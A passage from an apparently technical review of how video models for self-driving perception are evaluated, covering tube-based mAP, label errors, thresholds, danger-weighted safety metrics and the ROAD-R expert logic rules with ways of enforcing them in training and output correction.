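Video mAP exposes such gaps better because it scores whole tubes, but contestants can repair the tubes after detection. The winners of the 2021 ROAD contest for agents used YOLOv5, an earlier version of the single-frame detector, then filled the gaps in its tubes and deleted short tubes as likely errors. Their video mAP was 52.4%, against 43.3% for YOLOv5 without these steps. The winners for events interpolated missing boxes and scored 24.7%. Interpolation needs a box on each side of the gap, so a moving vehicle could not fill the gap until it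 detected the cyclist again.

A tube can also begin dangerously late and still count as correct. *A Survey on Deep Learning-based Spatio-temporal Action Detection* (2023) gives the usual measure of how well two tubes coincide:

tube overlap = overlap in time × average IoU of the boxes in the shared frames

Suppose a pedestrian is visible for the five seconds before the car would reach them, which is 50 frames at 10 frames a second. The model finds the pedestrian only in the last 15 frames, with an average box IoU of 0.7. The overlap in time is 15 / 50 = 0.3, so the tube overlap is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Khan and colleagues require only 0.2, so this counts as a correct detection. But at 50 km/h, the car is 21 metres from the pedestrian when the model first detects them, and it needs 23 metres to stop.

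This late tube would fail an overlap threshold of 0.5, but it gets partial credit because ROAD++ averages the scores at thresholds of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. A tube that covered only the first 15 frames would have the same overlap, but it would be much more useful to the planner, which could start braking while the pedestrian was still about 69 metres away.

Lenient matching also affects tests of newer kinds of model. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) describes a system that recognises roadworks using a vision-language model, a network that processes images and text together. The system found 96.5% of the work zones when any overlap in time between the prediction and the real event counted as a success, but it was right on 64.5% of individual frames. It was especially poor at recognising that the car was approaching a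 work zone, with an overlap in time of only 0.11. A car should slow down during the approach, so the high event score is weak evidence that the warning would come in time.

### Rare classes and wrong labels

mAP gives every class equal weight, so rare classes can have a large influence on it. This is an advantage over plain accuracy, since a model that always answered "move" would be right for about three quarters of the ROAD-Waymo frames. But estimates for classes with very few examples are unstable, and researchers often leave those classes out.

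Bao and colleagues built the EgoManeuver benchmark from seven driving datasets. It has 16 classes of sideways movement, such as turning, changing lane and pulling over. They left seven of these out of the mean average precision (mAP) because each had fewer than 20 test examples, and reported their accuracy separately. "Right nudge", a small move within the lane to avoid an obstacle, had one example.

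Choosing a model by mAP alone can favour a version that is worse at recognising rare manoeuvres. During training, Bao and colleagues normally show the model rare actions more often than they occur. When they stopped, the test mAP for sideways movements rose from 82.7% to 85.9%, but accuracy on the rare classes fell from 44.2% to 41.5% on the test videos and from 40.3% to 28.2% on the validation videos.

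A benchmark can also leave out whole situations. EgoManeuver excludes many work zones and the clips that its filters identify as night driving, and it contains less than an hour of driving on the left. Its scores therefore cannot support a claim about driving at night in Britain.

Errors in the reference labels limit what a test can prove, even for common classes. Logical checks led annotators to correct the labels of 6,276 of ROAD-Waymo's 54,000 tubes. Such checks catch contradictions but miss plausible mistakes, such as labelling a stationary pedestrian "waiting to cross" when they are waiting for a friend. Bao and colleagues audited a sample of their own test labels and judged 268 of 271 labels for sideways movement correct. The reviewers could see each label while they judged it, which may have made them too ready to agree.

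A label error rate of about 1% is low enough for comparing models that score 50% and 60%, but far too high for checking the hypothetical requirement from the previous section, which allowed the model to miss one pedestrian in 10,000. A test of 10,000 pedestrians would contain about 100 wrong labels, and one real miss would be hard to pick out without reviewing every apparent failure by hand.

Annotation rules can also make correct detections look wrong. The Oxford annotators left out parked vehicles and objects they considered too far away to matter. If a model detects an unlabelled distant car, the evaluator counts a false positive.

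### The choice of threshold

The ROAD baseline discards only detections with a confidence score below 0.025. This low threshold suits a benchmark because correct detections at the bottom of the ranking raise the average precision, while false positives ranked below the last correct detection do not lower it. The same threshold would be too low for driving, because a car that responded to every detection would brake constantly.

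A detector can find most objects but rank its detections poorly. Singh and colleagues report that YOLOv5 had a recall of 94% for active agents in Oxford, but a frame mAP of only 57%. It also gave high scores to false positives or wrong labels. A car could use that recall only if other sensors or later software removed most of the false alarms.

mAP depends on the order of the confidence scores, not their values, so it can also remain unchanged when retraining disables the detector. For example, if retraining halves every score, the ranking and the mAP stay the same, but a vehicle that still ignores everything below 0.5 will now ignore practically every pedestrian. Engineers therefore have to choose the threshold again after each retraining, using data kept separate from the final test.

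### Weighting errors by danger

Some researchers have proposed scores that penalise errors according to the harm they could cause. Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, combine distance, speed, detection time and the likely severity of a crash. Without its parts for tracking and for the accuracy of nearby boxes, their score is roughly:

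S = C × T × (A + P) / 2

A is 1 minus the ratio of misses plus false positives to real objects. P is the average intersection over union (IoU) of the boxes that match an object. C depends on the worst collision that a missed object could cause, and T depends on how long the system takes to detect dangerous objects.

To find C, software predicts every road user's position over a period slightly longer than the car needs to brake to a stop. It flags any undetected road user who would come closer than a minimum safe distance. C is 1 if the system has missed nobody in danger. Otherwise, C is 0.9 if a collision would have almost no effect, 0.75 if it would risk minor injuries, 0.5 if it would risk serious injuries and 0 if it would probably kill someone. T is 1 for delays of up to 0.1 seconds and falls steadily to 0 as the delay approaches the car's braking time.

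Suppose a detector misses one of the ten road users in a scene and reports one that does not exist. A is then 0.8. If P is 0.7 and both C and T are 1, the score is 0.75. The score falls to 0.56 if the missed road user would suffer minor injuries in a collision, and to 0 if the collision would probably be fatal. Suppose instead that the missed road user is in no danger, but the system takes one second to detect another who is in danger. At 50 km/h, with a braking time of 2.3 seconds, T is about 0.59 and the score is 0.44.

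Volk and colleagues applied their full metric to a scene from KITTI, a public driving dataset, after raising the speeds so that a collision was possible. The detector found five of nine objects and reported no false ones, giving a precision of 100% and a recall of 56%. One of the objects it missed was a cyclist in the car's path, so the safety score was 0. They then compared three detectors on KITTI recordings and on a simulated motorway:

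| Detector | KITTI: mAP | KITTI: safety score | Motorway: mAP | Motorway: safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| RRC | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

On KITTI, Faster R-CNN had a higher mAP than YOLOv3 but a slightly lower safety score. The reversal was larger on the motorway, where RRC had the lowest mAP and the highest safety score. According to Volk and colleagues, RRC detected the fewest objects but the most that were relevant to a collision. All three detectors date from 2018 or earlier, so these results are evidence about the metrics, not about current detectors.

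On a simulated country road, RRC found only 14% of the objects but got a safety score of 0.79, which Volk and colleagues class as "very good". The scene had just two objects, one too far away to matter. The researchers chose the values for C themselves and do not show that a system scoring 0.8 has fewer crashes than one scoring 0.6. C takes no account of false positives, so a phantom pedestrian that causes an emergency stop on a motorway lowers the score no more than a harmless one at the roadside.

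Calculating the metric requires the position and speed of every road user in physical units, which the labels in ROAD do not provide. The metric also does not measure action recognition, so a model that placed a perfect box around a signalling cyclist but missed the signal would score no lower for missing it.

A benchmark can also score the vehicle's response. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) tests whether models that turn video directly into driving actions react to a pedestrian or a car in their path. This avoids having to decide how much each missed detection matters, but it doesn't show which part of the scene the model failed to recognise.

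### The case for benchmarks

Benchmarks are still useful despite these gaps because they let researchers test different models on the same videos, with the same labels and rules. Manufacturers' private tests rarely allow this. The organisers of the 2021 ROAD contest withheld the test labels and limited each team to five submissions a day and 50 in all, to stop teams from finding the answers by trial and error.

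Many of the weaknesses described above were found because benchmark authors published more than a single average. Khan and colleagues' table of classes showed the poor result for "move left", and a public leaderboard showed the trouble with small objects. Bao and colleagues also published confidence intervals, calculated by resampling whole recordings. Their model scored 82.7% for sideways movements (interval 78.2% to 86.2%), and the strongest older model scored 81.2% (interval 77.5% to 84.7%). The overlap suggests that the 1.5-point lead could easily be due to the choice of test videos.

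The ROAD-Waymo baselines are also not a fair measure of deployed vehicles. They use a single camera and a public dataset of a few hours, whereas a robotaxi combines many cameras with lidar, radar and maps, and its developers can train on far more driving. Training can make a large difference. *Foundation4D* (2026) reports that a longer training run, which also covered other tasks, raised mAP from 34.7% to 47.0% for locating road users in three dimensions with four cameras.

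The developers measured that gain on in-house videos with five classes of their own, so outsiders cannot compare it with any score on ROAD-Waymo. Most evidence about deployed systems cannot be compared with those scores either. A manufacturer can reasonably say that its model is much better than the public baselines, but to check that claim, a regulator would need the company's own test results, broken down by distance, class and threshold.

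## Rules written by experts, and how often models break them

Benchmark scores depend on human labels, but some errors can be detected without them. If a video model reports that a traffic light is both red and green, a program can detect the conflict, even in a car that is carrying passengers. The program needs a list of expert rules, which are logical statements written by domain experts that every model output must satisfy.

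In *ROAD-R*, Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2023) wrote 243 expert rules for the Oxford videos, creating the first public driving dataset with rules in formal logic. Giunchiglia told Computer Vision News (2022) that deep learning should follow software engineering, where engineers normally write down requirements before they write the code.

### From scores to a yes-or-no check

For every box, the model gives each of 41 labels (10 for agents, 19 for actions and 12 for locations) a score between 0 and 1. Software then counts labels that score above a threshold as present and the rest as absent. This allows 2⁴¹ label sets, or about 2.2 trillion. Giunchiglia and colleagues call a prediction admissible if it breaks none of the rules. Only 4,985,868 label sets are admissible, about one in 441,000.

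Each rule is a list of alternatives, at least one of which must be true:

| Type of rule | Number | Example | As a list of alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual exclusion | 214 | A traffic light cannot be red and green | Not red, or not green |
| Implication | 27 | Anything that is crossing is a pedestrian or a cyclist | Not crossing, or pedestrian, or cyclist |
| Existence | 2 | There must be at least one agent | Pedestrian, or car, or cyclist, and so on through all ten agents |

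The other existence rule requires every agent except a traffic light to have a location.

The same model scores can break different rules, or none, depending on the threshold for assigning labels. Suppose a box at a marked crossing scores 0.7 for that location, 0.6 for the action "crossing", 0.45 for "pedestrian", 0.3 for "cyclist" and almost 0 for everything else. At a threshold of 0.5, the box has no agent label, so it breaks the existence rule and the rule about who can cross. At 0.4, the labels describe a pedestrian who is crossing, which the rules allow. At 0.2, the box is labelled as both a pedestrian and a cyclist, which breaks an exclusion rule.

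Khan explains that the Oxford baseline learns a separate yes-or-no decision for each label because an agent can have several labels at once. This design doesn't prevent the model from labelling the same agent both "red" and "green".

A prediction can satisfy every rule and still be wrong. For example, the model may label a pedestrian as waiting to cross on the right pavement when that person has stepped into the car's lane. The rules also apply only to boxes the model has drawn, so they cannot reveal a cyclist it has missed completely.

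### Choosing the rules

Giunchiglia and colleagues drafted rules by hand and removed those that followed from others. They then kept only the rules that every human label in the dataset satisfied, which they confirmed with a logic solver. The full list appears in an earlier version of the paper, *ROAD-R* by Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022), which describes writing the rules as negligible effort compared with annotating the videos.

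The researchers left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings" because real pedestrians often don't. If that rule were compulsory, it would rule out a correct report of someone crossing between parked cars, and detecting pedestrians matters most where they are unexpected. Expressing what people should do would require modal operators, which are logical symbols for ideas such as "ought to" or "possibly", and the team chose a simpler logic for its first attempt.

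ROAD-R also drops a valid rule, that an agent cannot move towards the car and away from it at the same time. Some human labels in the Oxford data break this rule by mistake, so keeping it would have made the dataset contradict itself. As a result, ROAD-R allows a cyclist to be labelled as both approaching and receding.

The same filter can keep a false rule if no label contradicts it. One of the 243 rules is "a cyclist cannot brake". Cyclists do brake, but the definition of the braking label mentions lit brake lights, and the annotators evidently never applied it to a bicycle. Another rule is "a red traffic light cannot be amber", although British lights show red and amber together just before they turn green. According to Khan, annotators gave each light a single state, so their labels could never break this rule.

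Even the rule against reporting red and green together has exceptions, because at some junctions a green filter arrow lights up beside a red light to let traffic turn. The 41 labels do not include arrows, so a model that reported both colours would describe the lamps correctly but break the rule. These three rules describe how people labelled the videos, and they do not always hold on real roads.

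Most of the exclusion rules are elementary. Of the 214 rules, 45 simply limit each agent to one type, such as car or bus. Another 101 separate traffic lights from road users, for example by ruling out a green light that turns left or a car that signals red. Three concern the colours of a light, and the remaining 65 cover everything else.

The list has no rules against some contradictions that could affect driving. A model can label a car as turning left and right at once, or as both stopped and moving away, without breaking a rule. It can also label a pedestrian in the middle of the car's lane as "waiting to cross", although the label's definition places the person on a pavement. Mistakes in the human labels may also have eliminated some of the missing rules, or nobody may have thought of them.

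### Nine predictions in ten

Giunchiglia and colleagues tested six video models on the rules. All six used the same basic detector but combined information from successive frames differently. The researchers varied the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 and counted the predictions that broke at least one rule. The share was above 90% even at 0.1, where it was lowest, and reached 99% at 0.9. (Computer Vision News gave a figure of 89%.) Most predictions broke about two rules.

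The models with the highest mean average precision (mAP) did not break the fewest rules. For example, RCGRU had a higher frame mAP than C2D (30.8% compared with 27.6%) but broke rules more often. Six models within about three points of each other are too few to establish a general pattern, but they show that a developer cannot use mAP as a substitute for checking the rules.

A model can break a rule by leaving out a required label as well as by giving contradictory ones, so a violation rate above 90% need not mean that the models constantly contradict themselves. A box with no labels breaks exactly two rules, because it has no agent and no location. A box labelled only "car" also breaks two, because it has no location and the rule that lists what cars can do requires at least one action. The average of about two violations is what one would expect if most boxes were blank or only partly labelled.

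The effect of the threshold also suggests that missing labels cause violations. Raising the threshold can only remove labels, which cannot create a conflict between those that remain, so violations of the exclusion rules must fall or stay the same. If the researchers counted the same boxes each time, the increase from just over 90% to 99% must have come from missing labels.

The number of faint boxes also affects how often a model breaks the rules. The Oxford baseline keeps very faint boxes, and the instructions for the *ROAD-R* code apply the rules to the detector's saved boxes and include no stricter cutoff. Suppose a frame produces 100 boxes, five around real road users with perfect labels and 95 faint ones with every label below 0.1. The model then breaks rules in 95% of its predictions, with an average of 1.9 violations per prediction, even though it never gives a box contradictory labels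 and a car that ignored faint boxes would receive only the five correct descriptions.

Low-confidence boxes would also help to explain why the violation rate did not follow mAP, because a low-confidence false positive barely affects mAP but counts as much towards the violation rate as a confident prediction.

The published figures do not separate contradictions from omissions, so the proportion of each is unknown. At a threshold of 0.5, all six models produced contradictions, each labelling at least one traffic light both red and green. The 2022 version of the paper also shows each model labelling an agent as both a pedestrian and a cyclist, and placing an agent on the left and right pavements at once.

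To support a safety claim, a developer would need to count contradictions and omissions separately and include only the boxes that the vehicle would act on. Redundant rules would also distort the count. For example, "a car cannot be crossing" follows from the rules that only pedestrians and cyclists cross and that a car is neither, so one mistake would count as two violations. The redundancy check should have removed the redundant rule.

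The six models date from 2022 or earlier, and current ones may break the rules less often. But any model that scores its labels separately can still output labels that contradict each other, so a developer would have to measure how often this happens.

### Checking the people who label

The logical checks on ROAD-Waymo's human labels also used expert rules. Khan and colleagues adapted the ROAD-R list into 251 rules before labelling began. A program checked the finished annotations and sent every violation back to the annotators. After four rounds, no violations remained. The annotators had corrected 6,276 tubes, about 12% of the total.

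The new list includes the rule that an agent cannot move both towards and away from the car. This rule was left out for the Oxford dataset because existing labels contradicted it. The rule came first for the American dataset, so the annotators had to correct the labels that broke it.

Finding annotation errors is probably the best-supported use of expert rules so far. A person reviews every violation and can check it against the video. The rules also find errors that a second annotator might repeat, such as an old action label left in place after a cyclist changed direction.

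A wrong rule can lead to the removal of a correct label. Suppose an annotator correctly labels a cyclist as braking, but a rule forbids that label. If the checks continue until no violations remain, the annotator has to remove the label or persuade someone to change the rule. If a developer then uses the same rules to check the model, the test would not reveal the mistake, because it would be in both the reference labels and the check. Keeping a record of every disputed rule, with the video frame that prompted the dispute, would reduce this risk.

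### What yes-or-no rules leave out

The ROAD-R rules apply to one box in one frame, after the software has turned its scores into labels. Many dangerous outputs satisfy all of them:

| Missing from the rules | An output that they allow |
|---|---|
| Time | A light is green, red and green again in three successive frames |
| Distance | A cyclist is "in vehicle lane", whether 5 or 50 metres ahead |
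| Uncertainty | "Red" scores 0.51 and "green" 0.49, so at a threshold of 0.5 the light is simply red |
| Traffic law | A car drives towards a red light without braking |

Giunchiglia and colleagues plan to add rules about time, such as "a traffic light becomes red after being green", and soft rules about what is likely. Rules about time are harder to write than they look. A British light turns amber between green and red, so a rule could require the model to report all three in that order. But if a bus hides the light for three seconds, the model may correctly report green before the bus passes and red afterwards. The rule would need an exception for frames where the light is hidden, and the system would have to recognise those frames reliably.

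With a soft rule, a system could treat a pedestrian away from a crossing as unlikely and require stronger evidence before reporting one. This might remove some false alarms, but it would also make the system slower to report the people drivers are least likely to expect. Using a soft rule to flag an output for further checks would be safer than using it to lower the output's score.

*A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) uses the ROAD-R data to test whether small changes to an image could make a system break rules that it previously obeyed. The researchers chose frames in which the rules held, then tested changes of five sizes. Their system had two networks, one to detect objects and one to choose the vehicle's action. Each had only six layers, whereas the video models in the ROAD-R experiment build on a 50-layer network. The method examines how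 close an output that obeys the rules is to breaking one, which a count of violations cannot show. It would have to work on much larger networks to be useful for a deployed video model.

Distance and traffic law have received more attention, but mainly in rules about how the vehicle behaves. *RBT4DNN* (2025) describes a way to test driving networks against requirements written in structured English. One example, based on a traffic law, is that the network must not accelerate if another vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in the same lane. Nobody can define "a vehicle within 10 metres" as a pattern of pixels, so the method learns how the terms in a requirement correspond to features of the training images.

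The requirements in *RBT4DNN* are necessary conditions for legal driving, so breaking one means breaking the law, but meeting one doesn't prove that the driving was legal. Such a rule can be useful even when the law is full of exceptions, because it can be limited to cases that are never allowed. Rules for a video model could work the same way. For example, a rule against "red and green" would become a rule against "red and green, with no arrow", which would require a label for arrows.

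*REDriver* (2024) covers a law on how vehicles should move at a junction when the light is green, yellow or red. Its program monitors Apollo, an open-source driving system, and corrects Apollo's plans when they come close to breaking the law. The researchers used scenarios designed to provoke violations and ran each one 100 times, with and without the program. Apollo obeyed the law considerably more often with it. They also measured how close each run came to a violation, which gives more information than a count of failures.

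Rules like these depend on a correct description of the scene. If the video model reports a red light as green, a car can satisfy the formal version of the law and still drive through the red light. These rules complement rules about the model's output but cannot replace them.

### Who counts as an expert

The ROAD-R researchers, who work in computer science and engineering, wrote the rules themselves. That was reasonable for a first dataset, but a manufacturer would need a wider group. A traffic engineer would know about filter arrows and the red-and-amber phase, and any regular cyclist would have objected to the rule "a cyclist cannot brake". Annotators know how people apply the labels in practice, and the engineers who build the planner know which contradictions would change the car's behaviour.

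The right group also depends on the operational design domain (ODD). Giunchiglia and colleagues note that traffic lights in some countries show green and amber together, and that some roads are closed to large vehicles. A company that expands to a new country would have to review its rules as well as retrain its model.

Rules can also be learned from data. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey, describes a method that extracts rules for recognising traffic signs from features such as shape and colour. *DRIVE* (2025) infers limits on a vehicle's movement from recorded driving, and after six rounds of training, the areas it marked as off limits had begun to coincide with real obstacles. Learned rules could reveal regularities that experts overlook, but they may also rule out events just because they are missing from the data.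 For example, if the recordings contain no pedestrians away from crossings, a program could learn that pedestrians never walk there. Someone would still have to review each rule before a safety case could rely on it.

Giunchiglia and colleagues acknowledge that their list may be incomplete, and a systematic review could find many of the gaps. Forty-one labels form 820 pairs, few enough for a small team to examine each one and record whether the two labels can occur together, and why. That would have caught the combination of a car turning left and turning right at once. Reviewing the 10,660 combinations of three labels would take longer, but is still feasible if software removes the cases that existing rules cover.

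The data can provide another check on the rules. The Oxford videos have only 560,000 labelled boxes, so at least 4.4 million of the nearly five million label sets the rules allow never appear in them. Some of these missing sets describe rare events that a model must be able to report, such as a cyclist with an unusual combination of manoeuvre and location. Others are impossible, and a reviewer could estimate how many by checking a random sample of the missing sets.

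Neither method shows which gaps matter. To find out, developers would have to start from the hazard analysis and identify which false descriptions could make the car cause harm. A rule that traffic lights cannot turn left probably prevents very few crashes. A rule that a vehicle cannot be stopped and moving away at the same time could matter much more, because a planner that relies on the "moving away" label may brake too late.

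## Making a model's output obey the rules

Developers can apply expert rules during training or to the model's output. Penalising a model for breaking the rules while it trains makes violations less likely but still possible. Correcting the output before it reaches the planner guarantees that every label set obeys the rules. Giunchiglia and colleagues tried both methods on the Oxford videos, separately and together. A company that buys a finished model from a supplier may only be able to correct its output, because adding a penalty requires access to the training process.

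### A penalty during training

A network learns by adjusting its weights to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how far its outputs are from the human labels. Giunchiglia and colleagues added a term for the rules:

L = α Σ (1 − t(r))

Here t(r) is the degree, from 0 to 1, to which the model's scores satisfy a rule r, and the sum covers all 243 rules. The constant α sets how much the rules count compared with the labels. The team tried values of 1, 10 and 100.

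Training changes the scores in small steps, so it needs a measure that improves gradually, which a yes-or-no rule does not provide. Fuzzy logic provides one by replacing "not" and "or" with arithmetic. "Not red" becomes 1 minus the score for red. "Or" has several possible formulas, and *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2023) sets out the three most common. The table applies them to the rule "not red, or not green" for a traffic light with a red score of 0.8 and a green score of 0.6. The two parts of the rule have the values 0.2 and 0.4.

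| Version | Formula for "a or b" | Degree satisfied | Penalty (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) | 1 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Gödel | The larger of a and b | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Łukasiewicz | a + b, but at most 1 | 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 | 0.4 |

The versions also change the scores in different ways. The Gödel penalty equals the lower of the two scores, so it pushes down only "green". The Łukasiewicz penalty pushes both down equally until they add up to 1, and the product penalty pushes both down but "green" harder. None of them contains information about the light's actual colour, which has to come from the human labels.

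An output can have a penalty of zero and still break the rule. If a box has a score of 0.1 for each of the ten agent types, the Łukasiewicz formula adds the scores up to 1, so the rule "there must be at least one agent" counts as fully satisfied. But at a threshold of 0.5, the box gets no agent label, which breaks the rule.

This may be one reason why the penalty barely reduced violations. Models trained with it still broke at least one rule in about nine out of ten predictions. The penalty affected accuracy more, but inconsistently. Across six models and three versions of the penalty, frame mean average precision (mAP) rose in 11 cases, fell in six and stayed the same in one. The largest rise was 1.4 points and the largest fall was 1.2.

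### When labels are scarce

Calculating the penalty takes a lot of memory because a detector evaluates tens of thousands of candidate boxes in every frame. A straightforward program stores a table with a number for every combination of box, rule and label. Stoian and colleagues calculated that ten frames with 55,000 boxes each, 200 rules and 50 labels would require 5.5 billion numbers, or about 20 GiB. Training needs five tables of that size.

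Most of the entries are zero because the average ROAD-R rule mentions fewer than three labels. The team's program therefore goes through the labels one at a time and updates a much smaller table, with one entry for each box and rule. It can train with all 243 rules in less than 25 GiB of memory. The standard method could handle at most 40 rules on the same graphics card.

With this program, the team tested how the benefit of the penalty depends on the amount of labelled video. The scores are frame mAP in per cent:

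| Share of labels used | No penalty | Product | Gödel | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24.5 | 24.5 | 26.3 | 26.2 |
| 20% | 26.8 | 27.0 | 30.8 | 29.1 |
| 50% | 31.6 | 31.7 | 32.7 | 34.1 |
| 100% | 33.4 | 33.3 | 32.2 | 34.4 |

The Łukasiewicz model scored higher with half the labels than the model without a penalty did with all of them. The validation scores are probably a little optimistic because they come from the best point in each training run, but the four-point gain with 20% of the labels is still hard to dismiss.

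The penalty needs no human labels, so developers can also apply it to unlabelled video. Stoian and colleagues trained on equal amounts of labelled and unlabelled video (10% each) and switched the penalty on only after a warm-up period. The product version reached 27.2%, compared with 24.5% for the model trained on the labelled part alone.

Rules are a weak substitute for labels because a model can satisfy them with wrong answers. A model that calls every traffic light red never breaks the rule that a light cannot be red and green at once. *Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers* (2024) analyses the same problem in systems that read two digits and add them. A system that reads 3 and 5 as 2 and 6 still gets the right total, so training on totals alone cannot correct the misreading.

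On ROAD-Waymo, Khan and colleagues added a penalty for breaking their 251 rules to the training loss, with small, mixed results. The Gödel penalty raised the test score for locations from 15.7% to 16.9% but lowered the score for actions from 16.0% to 15.7%. The Łukasiewicz penalty raised the scores for agents, actions and locations by 0.1 to 0.3 points. Training took about 2.75 times as long. The penalty is used only in training, so the finished model runs as fast as before.

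### Correcting the output

If a model labels a light both red and green, correction software has to remove at least one of the labels. With 41 labels and 243 rules, a change that repairs one violation can cause another, so the software has to handle all the rules together.

Giunchiglia and colleagues treat correcting the model's output as a weighted maximum satisfiability (MaxSAT) problem. The rules are hard clauses, which the answer must satisfy. Each of the model's 41 decisions, such as "red" or "not a bus", is a soft clause with a weight, and the answer may reverse it. A program called a solver finds the label set that satisfies every rule with the smallest total weight of reversed decisions.

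Deciding whether an admissible label set exists within a given penalty is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the number of labels. That limit concerns the hardest cases. ROAD-R is small and easy, with 41 labels, and most of its rules involve two labels each. The solver, MaxHS, took about a millisecond at most.

A millisecond per box can still be too slow. If a frame has 100 boxes and the solver handles them one after another, it could need 100 milliseconds, but the Oxford videos have a new frame every 83 milliseconds. A vehicle would have to discard the boxes with the lowest confidence scores before running the solver, or run several solvers at once. Its developers would also need a guaranteed upper limit on the solving time, which a set of measurements does not provide.

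The result depends on the weights, and Giunchiglia and colleagues compared three policies for setting them. The table shows each policy applied to the same light, with red at 0.8 and green at 0.6. The average precisions, 0.5 for "red" and 0.4 for "green", are invented.

| Policy | Weight of a decision | Cost of removing "red" | Cost of removing "green" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest flips | 1 | 1 | 1 |
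| Precision | The label's average precision | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Precision and score | Average precision × score | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 |

For a label that the model left out, the last policy uses 1 minus the score. The fewest-flips policy produces a tie, so the solver may return either colour. The other two policies remove "green". The software then sets the score for green just below the threshold, for example to 0.499 if the threshold is 0.5.

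If the light was green, the corrected output is consistent but wrong. The car stops at a green light, which is a nuisance and could lead to a rear-end collision. The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose the light is red, but the model gives red a score of 0.6 and green a score of 0.8. Removing "red" carries a penalty of 0.30 and removing "green" a penalty of 0.32, so the software removes "red" and passes "green" to the planner.

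The weights reflect how reliable each label is, not how much harm a mistake could cause. Developers could change this, since MaxSAT accepts any positive weights. If they multiplied the penalty for removing "red" by five, it would rise to 1.50 in this example and the car would stop. However, the car would also make more unnecessary stops at green lights.

### Why the fewest changes gave the worst scores

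At an overlap threshold of 0.5, correcting as few labels as possible lowered the frame mAP of all six models by 0.2 to 0.4 points. The two policies that use precision never lowered it, and raised it by at most 0.2 points.

Blank boxes may explain part of the difference. The rules don't allow a box without labels, so the software has to add at least one. A car would need an agent, an action and a location label. A traffic light needs only an agent label, since lights have no location and no ROAD-R rule requires a colour. The fewest-flips policy therefore turns a blank box into a colourless traffic light, with a score just above the threshold. That box would rank above any real traffic light that the model had scored lower.

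Policies based on precision can avoid this, but the resulting description may be no better. If three rare labels each have an average precision of 0.05, adding all three to a blank box carries a total penalty of about 0.15, while adding "traffic light" might carry a penalty of 0.6. The software would then report a nonexistent rare vehicle doing something unusual. This hardly affects the mAP, because the model's scores for those classes are already close to zero, but a planner might react to the vehicle. It would be safer to delete blank boxes before correcting the rest.

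### How solid is a gain of one point?

The best model in the experiment combined the Łukasiewicz penalty with correction by precision and score. It reached a frame mAP of 31.81%, against 30.78% for the same network without rules, and it had no violations. The penalty alone reached 31.78%, so correction raised the mAP by 0.03 points, but only correction guarantees that the output obeys the rules.

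The gain is hard to interpret because 31.81% is the best result from up to 81 combinations of settings, while the network without rules had no such settings to vary. The team tried nine thresholds for the correction and three values of α for each version of the penalty.

Picking the best of many results can produce a gain by chance. Suppose retraining the same network from different random starts gives scores with a standard deviation of half a point. The best of nine such networks would then beat a single one by about 0.7 points on average, even if the rules had no effect. The thresholds add less to this effect because they all apply to the same trained network. For the winning network, the three versions of the penalty gave 29.6%, 30.7% and 31.8%, a wider spread than the gain.

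Some evidence also suggests that the gain is real. The Łukasiewicz penalty improved four of the six models by 0.9 to 1.4 points, and Stoian and colleagues later measured a gain of 1.0 for the winning type of network. But the two teams overlap and used the same dataset, and the gains on ROAD-Waymo were much smaller. A small benefit on the Oxford videos seems likely, but it can't be relied on elsewhere.

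For a safety argument, whether correction does any damage matters more than the size of the gain. With weights based on precision, correction barely lowered the average score. However, this result depends on the threshold, and the best thresholds for the precision-and-score policy ranged from 0.5 to 0.9, depending on the model. Engineers cannot choose a vehicle's threshold just to suit the correction, because it also determines how many pedestrians the vehicle misses.

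### Layers that build the rules into the network

Developers can also add the rules to the network as a final layer that adjusts its scores. If they train the network with this layer in place, it can learn to work with the adjustments. An early design, the coherent-by-construction network, could handle only rules with at least one positive label, such as "if it is crossing, it is a pedestrian or a cyclist". That excludes 214 of the 243 ROAD-R rules, because those 214 only specify which labels cannot occur together. In *CCN+*, Giunchiglia, Tatomir and colleagues extended the design to any rule in propositional logic and tested it on 19 datasets.

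*Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt, 2026) describes the CCN+ layer, which goes through the labels in a fixed order and adjusts each score to fit the decisions already made. A simple version of this could get stuck. For example, it might process car, crossing and pedestrian in that order under two simplified rules, "anything crossing is a pedestrian" and "nothing is both a car and a pedestrian". If it accepts "car" and then "crossing", it has no valid choice for "pedestrian", because one rule requires that label and the other forbids it.

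To prevent this, software combines the rules before training starts. From these two rules it derives "a car cannot be crossing", which the layer applies as soon as it reaches "crossing". The software repeats this step backwards through the whole list, so that every decision leaves at least one valid choice for the next label. The finished label set therefore obeys all the rules, regardless of the image or what the network has learned.

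The order in which a layer processes the labels can change its output. If the network scores "red" at 0.8 and "green" at 0.6, a layer that starts with "red" keeps that score and has to lower "green", for example to 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. A layer that starts with "green" keeps the 0.6 and lowers "red" to 0.4, so at a threshold of 0.5 it reports a green light even though the network scored red higher. Buleshnyi and colleagues put the labels that appear in the most rules first. For a vehicle, it would make more sense to put "red" before "green", so that the car stops when the two conflict.

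*PiShield* (Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024) provides such layers as a software package. The user writes the rules in a text file, one per line, and adds the layer either during training or only to the finished model. On ROAD-R, training with the layer raised the average frame mAP from 28.8% to 30.3%. The package guarantees that the output obeys the rules "regardless of input".

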